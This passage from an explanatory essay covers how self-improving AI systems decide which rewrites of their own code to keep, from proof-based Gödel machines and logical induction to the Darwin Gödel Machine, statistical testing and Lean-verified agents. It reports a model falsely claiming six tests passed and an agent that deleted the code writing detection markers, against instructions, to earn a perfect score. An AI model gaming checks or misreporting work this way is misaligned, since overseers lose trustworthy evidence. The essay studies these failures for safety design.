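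Changing the logic does not settle what the machine should do. Schmidhuber's *check()* ignores proofs of the negation, so the machine would make the switch in LP as well as in classical logic. Paraconsistency protects the core from rewrites unrelated to the contradiction, but this contradiction is about the rewrite itself.

The designer therefore needs a further rule, such as approving a rewrite only if the core has proved the target theorem and has not proved its negation. The core cannot in general show that the negation has no proof, so it can only search for one for a limited time. A sensible design would have one searcher look for a proof of the theorem and a second look for a proof of the negation, give both the same amount of time, and reward the second if it succeeds.

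While the conflict lasts, the core should normally keep its present code, because it can make a postponed rewrite later, but a bad rewrite may destroy the part of the system that would have undone it. Keeping the present code is not always safe, since that code may be doing harm that the rewrite would stop. For a machine such as a robot, the designer would have to specify a separate safe state that the machine enters without waiting for a proof.

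The core should also treat the conflict as a sign that something is wrong. A truth maintenance system would trace it to two premises, the one about comparisons and the one that the clock is accurate. If a second clock gives the same timings, the premise about comparisons is probably false, because merge sort also spends time copying items. The core can then withdraw that premise and look up every earlier rewrite that relied on it. If it kept a copy of the old code, it can restore it, though this does not undo anything the system has already done in the world.

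All these methods work only once two conclusions contradict each other. The false axiom about the robot's motor didn't conflict with anything until the motor burned out, so a core using any of these logics could have approved running the motor at double speed.

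## Cores that hold degrees of belief

A core can avoid some contradictions if its axioms describe the world in probabilities, because an observation doesn't contradict a prediction that had a probability below 1. Schmidhuber made this point about the Gödel machine. He suggested probabilistic axioms for it because all physical hardware makes errors. With such axioms, a theorem about the machine is at best true with a stated probability.

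### A reading with a probability of one in a billion

In the earlier example, the axioms implied that bit 7 of the memory held 0, the machine read 1, and any statement followed from the contradiction. Suppose the axioms instead give a probability of 10^−9 that a stray particle flips the bit before the reading, and a probability of 10^−8 that the machine misreads a bit. A reading of 1 then has two possible explanations. The bit flipped and the machine read it correctly (about 10^−9), or the bit still holds 0 and the machine misread it (about 10^−8). By Bayes' theorem,

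P(flip, given a reading of 1) ≈ 10^−9 / (10^−9 + 10^−8) ≈ 0.09.

The core should still give a higher probability to bit 7 holding 0 than to it holding 1. If a second, independent reading also gives 1, the bit can hold 0 only if the machine misread it twice, which has a probability of about 10^−16. The probability of a flip then rises to about 0.9999999, and the core has revised its belief without deriving a contradiction.

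The probabilistic axiom is also closer to the truth. A gigabyte of memory has eight billion bits, so at this rate about eight would flip, and the chance of no flips is about 0.03%.

The method fails if the machine receives a reading to which the axioms assign a probability of exactly 0, because the formula then divides zero by zero. A designer therefore has to leave some probability for every reading the machine could receive, including readings with causes that nobody has thought of. A wrong probability can also cause damage. If the axioms wrongly assign a 99.9% chance that doubling the speed of a robot's motor doubles its reward, the core may approve the change and burn out the motor. The core would lower its estimate afterwards, which might prevent the same damage to another robot.

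### What still has to be consistent

Even in a probabilistic machine, the core derives statements such as "the probability of a bit flip is 10^−9" by ordinary proof. Suppose one axiom gives the manufacturer's flip rate of 10^−9, and another, about error correction, implies a rate of 10^−12 for the same bit. The core can then prove that 10^−9 = 10^−12. Multiplying both sides by 10^12 gives 1,000 = 1, and from this contradiction the core can derive any target theorem.

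The axioms of probability theory are unlikely to make the core inconsistent, because mathematicians can construct models of them in set theory. The danger comes from the specific probabilities and from the axioms about hardware and the environment.

The machine also has to record its readings differently. *State2theorem* turns a reading into a theorem that is treated as certain, such as "bit 7 held 1". A probabilistic machine should record only that the reading routine returned 1, since that value may be wrong.

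Schmidhuber noted that proof checking has to allow for errors too. If the hardware makes one error in 10^12 steps, a proof of ten billion steps has about a 1% chance of containing an error. Checking the proof again on separate hardware makes a random error much less likely to go unnoticed, but any bug in the checker's code will be present in both runs.

### Why ordinary probability cannot be unsure of a theorem

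A core could approve many more rewrites if it could also act on mathematical claims that are probably true but unproven. For example, it might test a new sorting routine on a million lists and find no errors, but have no proof that the routine is correct. A designer might want the core to conclude that the routine is 99.9% likely to be correct, but ordinary probability theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1 for a claim that can be proved or disproved.

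*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two reasons we might not know a computer's output. We might not know its input, which could depend on a coin toss we did not see, and only an observation could tell us how the coin landed. Or we might know exactly what it calculates, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but not have had time to work out the answer, even though we could do so just by thinking.

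Probability theory handles uncertainty about a coin toss well, but not uncertainty about a digit of π that nobody has computed. One of its laws is that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from mathematics alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. In the same way, every theorem must have probability 1 even before anyone has proved it. No program can obey this law for all of arithmetic, because its probabilities would separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, which no algorithm can do.

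The law also assumes that the system is consistent. In an inconsistent system, a statement and its negation would both need probability 1, but their probabilities must add up to 1.

Several philosophers and mathematicians have proposed relaxing the law until someone proves that A implies B. This lets a reasoner be unsure of the digit but does not specify what probability to assign in the meantime.

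### A system with probabilities about its own probabilities

A self-improving AI also has to reason about its own beliefs and those of its successors. A proof-based system that reasons about its own theorems runs into the limits that Gödel, Tarski and Löb found. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can avoid some of these limits by assigning probabilities to statements. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls this result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a language cannot define its own truth.

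Write P(φ) for the probability that the system gives to a statement φ, and let the system's language include a symbol for P. A designer might want the system to know its own probabilities exactly, so that if P(φ) = 0.7, it is certain that P(φ) = 0.7. But consider a statement G that is equivalent to "P(G) < 1":

- If P(G) = 1, the system is certain that P(G) = 1. It is therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) = 0.
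- If P(G) < 1, the system is certain that P(G) < 1. It is therefore certain that G is true, so P(G) = 1.

Both cases are impossible. Christiano and his co-authors therefore asked for slightly less:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1, for all fractions a and b.

The system then knows its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not exactly. It can give G probability 1 and be certain that P(G) is above 0.999, above 0.999999, and so on, but it cannot be certain that P(G) equals 1. Probabilities with this property exist even when the language includes ordinary arithmetic. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem and does not provide a way to compute them.

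In 2014, Benja Fallenstein found that the system still permits the procrastination paradox, in which an agent never presses a button because it always trusts itself to press it later. The probabilities can satisfy all the system's requirements while giving probability 1 to "the agent presses the button at some step" and probability 0 to the agent pressing it at each particular step. An agent with these probabilities would wait at every step. So replacing proof with probability is not enough to make an agent's trust in its later decisions reasonable.

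### Logical induction as a stock market

Garrabrant and colleagues found a method that a computer can in principle carry out. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where every mathematical statement has a share. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every share and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives the statement a 75% probability.

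Meanwhile, a slow *deductive process* outputs theorems. By day n, it might have output every theorem that has a Peano arithmetic proof of at most n characters. The reasoner aims to set sensible prices long before the proofs appear.

Traders are programs that read the prices each day and place orders. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and a proof appears on day 20. By then the trader has spent $10 on shares worth $20. From then on, it makes a guaranteed profit of 50 cents a day.

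A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", but neither φ nor ψ is provable. A trader who has bought ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent $5. At least one statement must be true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings on a given day under every assignment of true or false to statements that fits the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if, over all days and all these assignments, its net worth never falls below some fixed level but can rise without limit. A trader is *efficient* if the time it takes to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices meet it.

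They prove that a program can meet the criterion for any deductive process. On day n, their algorithm works as follows:

1. It takes the first n programs from a list that includes every efficient trader, and restricts them to budgets so that their losses are limited.
2. It merges them into one large trader, in which trader number k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2^−(k + b).
3. It searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars that day, whichever statements turn out to be true.

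The merged trader's gains over all days add up to less than $1, so it cannot exploit the market. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the merged trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

The third step is possible without contradiction even for a statement about its own price, such as "the price of this share today is below 50 cents", because a trader's orders must change gradually as prices change. Otherwise, a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents, sell at any other, and make money whatever the price was. When orders change gradually, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. If the reasoner faces a new statement of this kind every day, with a threshold of 80 cents, its prices approach 80 cents.

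*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, calls logical induction a partial solution.

### What a logical inductor learns about consistency

Logical inductors can learn patterns without waiting for proofs. Suppose statement n in a list is "the new routine correctly sorts test list n", and every statement is true and can be proved by running the routine, although this may take a very long time. As n grows, the probability that the inductor assigns to statement n on day n approaches 1, however much later the proof arrives. The result applies to any list of theorems that an efficient program can write down.

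An inductor can learn to trust a formal system in the same way. For any computable function f, such as f(n) = 10^n, let statement n be "Peano arithmetic has no proof with f(n) or fewer symbols that ends in a contradiction". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the price of statement n on day n approaches $1. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor whose deductive process uses only Peano arithmetic can also learn to trust ZFC in this sense.

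A program could easily achieve these results by assuming that every system is consistent until it finds a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore add a harder test. Given an efficient way to list inconsistent systems, a logical inductor learns to reject system n by day n, even if that system's shortest contradiction is far too long to find by then. This could help a designer comparing many similar sets of axioms, but the theorem doesn't limit how long the inductor may take to reject a single inconsistent system.

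The probability that an inductor assigns to the consistency of Peano arithmetic, meaning that no proof of any length reaches a contradiction, settles strictly between 0 and 1. Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes this statement, and an inductor never becomes certain about a statement that its deductive process leaves open.

All these theorems about what an inductor learns assume that the deductive process uses a consistent system. If it publishes theorems that contradict each other, no assignment of true or false to statements fits them all. From that day on, there are no possibilities in which to value a trader's holdings, so no trader can exploit the market and any prices meet the criterion. An inductor with inconsistent axioms might price a statement and its negation at 90 cents each forever. A core that used logical induction would not derive every statement from a contradiction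 in its axioms, but the criterion would no longer rule out absurd beliefs, so a designer would still need to know that the axioms were consistent.

### Trust in its own future beliefs

Because of the Löbian obstacle, a proof-based agent cannot in general rely on what its successor will prove. A logical inductor can rely on its own later prices in a similar way. Roughly, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

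P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

Suppose φ is "this rewrite never deletes a file" and its price today is 30 cents. The inductor's probability for φ, given that φ's price in a thousand days will be above 95 cents, should be at least about 95%. The inductor also learns not to expect its prices to drift in a predictable direction. If it can predict that a price will be higher tomorrow, it raises the price today.

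This trust has an exception for paradoxical sentences. Let φ be "the later price of φ is below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so the inductor should not believe φ just because it will later. The exact theorem allows for this by treating the condition as only partly met when the later price is just above p.

The theorem covers an inductor that runs the same algorithm for longer, not a successor with a different design. It also covers only beliefs, because an inductor does not choose actions. A designer who added a rule for acting would have to deal with procrastination again. Suppose an agent waits as long as the price of "I press the button eventually" is above 95 cents. If the agent never presses the button, the inductor learns not to expect a press within any computable time limit. But the quoted statement has no time limit, so its price could apparently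 stay at 97 cents forever, and the agent would never press the button. A deadline would prevent this, as it does for a proof-based agent.

### Guarantees that come without a date

The theorems describe an inductor's prices as the number of days grows without limit, but a designer would want to know whether the prices are reliable on the day the core approves a rewrite. An inductor would still meet the criterion if we replaced its prices for the first million days with random numbers. A core that approved a rewrite on day 1,000 because of a high price would therefore have no guarantee that the price was sensible.

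Waiting longer helps, but nobody can calculate in general how long is enough. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem and every threshold below $1, the day after which the theorem's price stays above that threshold. We could then take any statement and search for a proof while checking whether its price stayed above each threshold after the computed day. A theorem would pass every check. The price of any other statement settles below $1, so it would eventually fail one. This would give us a method for deciding whether any statement is a theorem, and no such method exists.

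The algorithm is also extremely slow, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They give no running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm tries traders and prices. But the algorithm finds prices by brute force. A hundred statements priced in whole cents allow about 10^200 different price lists, and the algorithm may need prices much finer than a cent. To enforce the budgets, it also has to consider which combinations of truth values fit the published theorems, and a hundred statements have about 10^30 combinations. A designer could protect the market against a narrower class of traders, which would make the inductor faster but less capable.

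### When an agent would leave its later decisions alone

Degrees of belief may still help explain why an agent would keep its own design. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives proofs for agents that maximize expected utility and describes the proofs as mathematical sketches.

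Some such agents would change their design if they could. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. But after seeing heads, an ordinary expected-utility maximizer has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays.

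Demski and colleagues therefore study *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything, so it pays the $10. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy, a table with an action for every possible observation. If the world rewards only outward behaviour, not how the agent produces it, then any policy that includes rewriting itself has an equally valuable alternative that behaves identically without the rewrite. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The proof is simple, but a real agent cannot plan its response to everything in advance.

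UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time. It can trap itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on two occasions, for $10 if it presses green twice, $5 if it presses red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one too. A rewrite that made it press green would then be an improvement. Demski and colleagues first assume that such traps do not occur, but they admit that this assumption does too much of the work. Their main result uses five others:

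| Assumption | Rough meaning |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A rewrite changes the response to only one other observation and cannot force another rewrite. |
| Fine-grained fairness | Making the rewrite is worth the same as pretending to make it and later taking the action it would have forced. |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects its later self's part of the best pair of actions, whatever it turns out to be, to do at least as well as the best pair it can name. |
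| Action coordination | The later action that looks best by itself is also part of the best pair. |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent knows that it will maximize expected utility, but not which action it will take. |

Suppose a delivery robot could rewire itself to always brake for obstacles, which would be worth 0.7. Fine-grained fairness implies that pretending to rewire itself and then braking is also worth 0.7. The best pair of actions is worth at least that much; say it is worth 0.8. The last three assumptions imply that the robot expects at least 0.8 if it acts well now and leaves the later choice open. It therefore has no reason to rewire itself, even though it has not worked out what it will do when it meets an obstacle.

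Demski and colleagues consider faith in joint argmax a strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The limit on self-modification is also severe, since a self-improving AI would want to change far more than one response.

Even with these assumptions, the theorem shows only that the agent does not strictly prefer a rewrite. An indifferent agent might still remove a safeguard. The result also holds whatever the agent's utility function is, so an agent with a harmful goal would keep its design too. And since the model ignores the cost of thinking, it gives no reason for an agent to install a faster proof checker. The theorem is about keeping a design, so it does not help a Gödel machine decide when to change its own.

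The proofs also require the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 system could handle these, but Demski and colleagues note that no practical computer could run it. They prefer to build on logical induction, which creates new difficulties for an updateless agent. An inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything, so the agent would be unwise to make commitments based on them. The agent would also need probabilities for its own future states of belief, and a full description of such a state is much longer than any statement the inductor has priced by then. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that handles these long descriptions. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with further conditions, it could support a more realistic theorem, but they have not proved one.

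## What recent self-improving systems rely on

Programs that rewrite their own code now exist, and most use tests to decide which rewrites to keep. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that practical systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical approximations and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring). A few systems rely on a proof checker, but usually to judge their work rather than their rewrites.

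### The Darwin Gödel Machine step by step

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that in practice nobody can prove whether a change to an AI system will help. For example, a tool for running tests might help an agent built on one language model and confuse an agent built on another. They therefore make a change and measure the result.

Their system improves coding agents. A coding agent is a program that gives a task to a language model, carries out the commands the model writes, and returns the output to the model. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The language model stays frozen, so an agent can change only the program around it. Each of 80 rounds produces one new agent:

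1. The system picks a parent from an archive, which at first contains only the original agent.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks. Agents that pass this stage get 50 more, and on one benchmark the strongest get another 140.
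5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

Step 5 demands far less than the Gödel machine's target theorem, because the new agent may be worse than its parent. Scores matter mainly in step 1. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

Suppose the archive holds three agents. The first solves 50% of its tasks and has no children, so its weight is 0.5. The second also solves 50% but has four children, which reduces its weight to 0.1. The third solves 20% and has no children, so its weight is about 0.047. The system picks them as parents with probabilities of about 77%, 15% and 7%. Weak agents can still become parents, and this proved useful. The best agent on one benchmark descends from two agents that scored below their own parents.

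### What the tests showed

The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source Python projects. The original agent solved 20.0%. The score on the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One useful change let the agent replace an exact piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. Another made it try a task several times and use a language model to choose the best attempt.

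Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot figures here come from the 50 tasks they used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

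The archive made the largest difference. Self-improvement in the strict sense contributed less than a reader might expect from the system's name. When the original agent made every change, so that the agent making the changes never improved, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system.

The best agent's score on Polyglot fell from 38.0% on the 50 search tasks to 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the original agent scored about 14% on both. When a search picks the highest of many noisy scores, that score is usually partly luck, and the search may also favour changes that suit those particular tasks. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) treats this as a general problem of learning theory. An agent that modifies itself on limited evidence can move into a family of predictors too large for its data, and a good score then no longer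 guarantees good performance on new cases. The guarantee holds only if the family the agent can reach stays limited.

The improvements carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, the evolved agent scored only about one point higher than the original with either of two other models. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot result is weak support.

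In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code. If a machine had to install each rewrite before trying it, and failures were independent, it would still be able to edit code after ten rewrites in only about one of 800 attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine can tolerate this failure rate because it runs each new agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to anything else, and keeps the agent's parent in the archive. The method is therefore much less suitable for rewrites whose effects appear only after the system has acted in the world.

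### A perfect score for removing the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running the command. In one case, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. A hidden function then checked the model's own text for those markers, whose presence there would show that the model was imitating a tool. The maximum score was 2, for an agent that avoided such imitation and used real tools throughout.

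Agent 96 reached 1.67 with methods such as deleting invented results from the output. Agent 114 reached 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The checking function therefore had no markers to detect, and the original fault remained. Zhang and colleagues report that agents cheated this way more often when they could see the checking functions.

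Hiding the checking function was not enough because the agents could still edit code that the evidence passed through. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, a later system called AIDE² keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. Hiding the evaluation makes it harder for the agent to tailor its rewrites to the test, but the designer also has to prevent the agent from changing how evidence is collected.

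### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding tasks will also be good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, drop this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026). They judge an agent by its *clade*, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks, but its two children solve only 10 and 12. Agent B solves 24, and its children solve 30 and 33. A scores higher than B, but B and its children (B's clade) have solved 87 of 180 tasks, compared with 52 for A's clade. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually develop B further. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system represents its uncertainty about each clade's success rate as a probability distribution and chooses by drawing randomly from these distributions.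 A clade with few results so far can therefore still be chosen.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of each clade could simulate the original Gödel machine's decisions. The real system only estimates those values from test results, so it does not have the Gödel machine's guarantee. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that the system still beat earlier methods with less computing time, and that one of its agents matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on a smaller version of SWE-bench.

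Other systems have made more of the process editable than the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which the procedure that maintains the archive and selects parents never changes. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes hyperagents, which combine the agent that solves tasks and the agent that rewrites both agents in one editable program. This lets the system improve how it makes improvements. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

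The Red Queen Gödel Machine even changes the evaluators along with the agents. It is meant for tasks with no fixed answer, where a fixed test may be impossible. This is the least reassuring arrangement for safety, because the agents and evaluators might improve together or might drift together towards standards that are easy to satisfy.

### A lifetime error budget

A designer who relies on tests can at least limit how often chance misleads them. Wu and colleagues do this in their Statistical Gödel Machine, which adopts a rewrite only after the rewrite has passed a test on fresh data. The designer sets an error budget δ for the system's whole life, such as 5%. One way to divide it is to allow test number k an error rate of

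α_k = δ/(k(k + 1)).

With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the tenth about 0.045%. These rates add up to at most 5% however many tests the system runs, so if each test is valid, the chance that the system *ever* adopts a change that does not improve its score is at most 5%.

This avoids a constant error rate, which would eventually make a fatal error almost certain, but later tests need more data. Suppose a rewrite raises the average score by one percentage point, and the designer wants a 90% chance of recognising the improvement. With a simple test that Wu and colleagues describe, about 236,000 comparisons are enough for the first test and about 631,000 for the thousandth. The size of the improvement matters much more than the test's place in the sequence, since an improvement of half a point would take four times as many comparisons as one of a full point.

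The 5% applies only to the average of one score that the designer declared in advance. Suppose a new agent solves two percentage points more tasks than the old one, but deletes the user's files once in 10,000 tasks. If the score ranges from 0 to 1, those deletions can lower the average by at most 0.01 percentage points, so the new agent still has a higher average score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not limit catastrophic losses. It also cannot correct a badly chosen score, and the guarantee no longer holds if the kinds of task change after the test.

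In their experiment with an image classifier, the first candidate gained 11.7 points on development data and 11.9 in the fresh test, so the system adopted it. The next candidate gained 0.43 points on development data, but the gain did not hold up in a fresh test. Of 25,000 comparisons, only the candidate was right in 401 and only the current classifier was right in 405, so the system rejected the candidate.

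The Statistical Gödel Machine's advantage over ordinary testing is less clear. In a simulated task of choosing settings for a numerical method, Wu and colleagues first tried accepting any candidate that looked better in eight trials. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, this rule accepted at least one change that was no improvement. The Statistical Gödel Machine never did so, but it needed nearly nine times as many comparisons. A simpler rule that allowed every test the same 5% error rate also avoided these errors, and it finished with a slightly higher score for less work.

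The budget can also end progress. If the strength of evidence from any one test has a fixed limit, the shrinking error rates eventually become too strict for any test to meet. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number of rewrites the system ever accepts is then finite. A designer could allow longer tests, but starting a new budget instead would give up the lifetime guarantee.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies the same kind of budget to agents that propose their own edits. Such an agent might learn to exploit any error the tests still allow, and each edit can change the conditions the agent will work in. The paper adds a correction for those changes but does not prove that the combined method is safe.

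Even a Statistical Gödel Machine needs a fixed core. Wu and colleagues require that no rewrite can reach the evaluator, the fresh data, the testing code or the record of the remaining budget. This core has the same role as the proof checker, but it checks statistics instead of proofs.

### Agents that may change everything except Lean

A proof checker is an attractive evaluator for the same kind of search, since a valid proof is much harder to fake than a log entry. Li and colleagues built self-modifying agents that prove theorems in Lean. The agents share one language model, which does not change. The rest of the system has two parts:

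| Frozen | Open to rewriting |
|---|---|
| Lean and its library | How the agent plans, attempts and repairs a proof |
| The code that scores agents | The instructions to the language model |
| The rules for updating the set of problems | The agent's tools |
| The check on the agent's record of its reasoning | The code that proposes further rewrites |

When an agent reports that it has solved a problem, the frozen code checks the claim by adding the agent's proof to the original theorem and running Lean again. It rejects proofs that contain new top-level commands, because an agent could use one to substitute an easier theorem. It also rejects proofs that contain *sorry* or *admit*, placeholders that make Lean accept a step without a proof. The agent's code runs in a separate process on a copy of its files, and the system rejects or reverses any attempted change to the frozen code.

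These precautions address the weakness that agent 114 exploited. An agent can delete its logs or rewrite its reports, but it still has to produce a proof of the right theorem that Lean accepts.

The original agent was deliberately simple and wrote one proof, which it checked once. Li and colleagues let the system evolve for 15 generations on a set of 76 problems. The set initially held 27 easy lemmas, 46 competition-style problems and three very hard ones, and the original agent solved 28 of the 76. After a successful generation, the system could replace up to six problems that every agent had solved. Once the best agent had solved at least 70% of the problems at one level, the replacements came from the next level.

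On 244 separate problems, the original agent solved 12.7%, and the best agent evolved on a changing set of problems solved 45.1%. When the set of 76 problems stayed the same, the best agent reached 32.0%. Li and colleagues conclude that an agent improves more if its problems get harder. The evidence is thin because they ran each version once, so they give no estimate of how much the results vary. They also tested nine agents from the changing set and only two from the fixed set, which gave the changing set more chances to produce a high score.

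Progress was not steady, and an agent from generation 9 solved only 11.9% of the separate problems, fewer than the original. Most of the useful changes were modest. The agents learned to read Lean's error messages, retry a limited number of times, and check whether a lemma existed before using it, because the language model often invented lemma names. Several agents tried to split theorems into smaller lemmas but usually failed to combine the results. Goedel-Architect, a proof system with a human-designed method and a different language model, solves 99.2% of the same test problems.

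Lean checks whether an agent has proved a particular theorem, and agents are selected as parents by how many problems they solve. Lean does not approve the rewrites themselves. A search of this kind can produce a worse agent, as the one from generation 9 shows, even though every proof that agent gets credit for is valid. In a Gödel machine, by contrast, the theorem has to be about the rewrite.

The division limits the damage from a bad rewrite. Unless Lean or the surrounding code has a flaw, a bad agent finds fewer proofs but cannot get a false theorem accepted. This is a strong safeguard for a system that only outputs proofs, but it would not protect one that also sends messages or controls machinery.

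The frozen part can also contain errors. Li and colleagues used version 4.30.0, which predates the releases that fixed eight soundness bugs in the summer of 2026, so it may have contained some of those bugs. They do not report that any agent exploited one. A system that evolved for much longer would have more opportunities to do so, and its rules would prevent it from repairing the checker.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

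*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and others, proposes extending the frozen checker to systems that act in the world. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

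Take a warehouse robot that moves at 2 metres per second. The world model might include these assumptions:

- The robot needs at most 1.2 metres and 1.2 seconds to stop.
- People walk at no more than 2 metres per second.

The specification is that the robot never hits anyone while it is moving. In the 1.2 seconds the robot takes to stop, a person walking towards it covers up to 2.4 metres. The verifier can therefore approve a controller that always brakes when someone comes within 3.6 metres, as long as the sensors are accurate and the robot reacts at once.

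Critics reply that the proof applies to the model, not the warehouse. If somebody runs towards the robot at 4 metres per second, the robot needs 6 metres of clearance, and the controller brakes too late. A wet floor could have the same effect. The proof remains valid in both cases because it does not cover them.

The proposal's defenders do not claim that a proof can remove this gap. One answer is to use a cautious model that covers a range of possible behaviour instead of a single prediction. The designer could assume that people may run at 8 metres per second, although the robot would then stop far more often. Another answer is to compare the model with sensor readings and switch to a simple safe mode when they disagree. The robot can still stop in time if it detects the runner at 8 metres, but not if it first detects the runner at 5 metres.

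Defenders can also say that tests have a similar gap, since a thousand safe days in one warehouse don't show what will happen on a wet floor. With an explicit model, at least other people can read it and object to the line about walking speed. This is a good argument for the method in settings that engineers can describe well. It is much less convincing for an AI that writes software, negotiates or does research, because nobody knows how to write down all the ways such work can cause harm. A capable planner would also search for plans that pass the verifier, and some of those may pass only because the model leaves something out.

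Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme on this approach in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. By October 2026, parts of the proposal were in use, but no one appears to have combined all three parts for a general-purpose AI. The Lean agents have a strong verifier and exact specifications but need no model of the physical world. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors work on software benchmarks and have no safety specification that a verifier could check.

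### What better theorem proving changes

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*).

Finding proofs has always been difficult for proof-based designs. Schmidhuber's original searcher tries short programs in a fixed order and could take thousands of years to reach a useful one. A language model can propose likely proofs directly, and the checker checks them like any others. This greatly weakens the old objection that a self-improving system could never find the proofs it needs, at least for claims about mathematics and code.

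The designer still has to state the right theorem. Suppose a designer wants proof that a new program never deletes a file that is in use. In the designer's model of the computer, the operating system refuses every such deletion, so the theorem is true of every program, including one that tries to delete every file it can find. On a real computer that allows such deletions, that program would destroy open files. An AI could supply the proof in seconds, and Lean would rightly accept it. When proofs took months, the people writing them had to study the model closely and might have noticed that this proof was suspiciously easy.

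Mathematicians face a smaller version of this problem. Before they rely on a Lean proof of a famous conjecture, someone has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions match what they mean by the conjecture. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, and many experts can do it. A self-improving AI might need a new target theorem for each of a million rewrites, and people could not read them all.

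One solution is to choose the form of the theorem in advance. Amin's self-modifying interpreter, for example, requires every change to preserve earlier results. People then have to review only one general statement, and a language model can do the rest. The method suits changes that make a program faster or extend what it accepts. Nobody has a comparable statement for "this change makes the system better at research without making it more dangerous". A language model could draft one, but no proof checker can verify that the draft matches what the designer meant.

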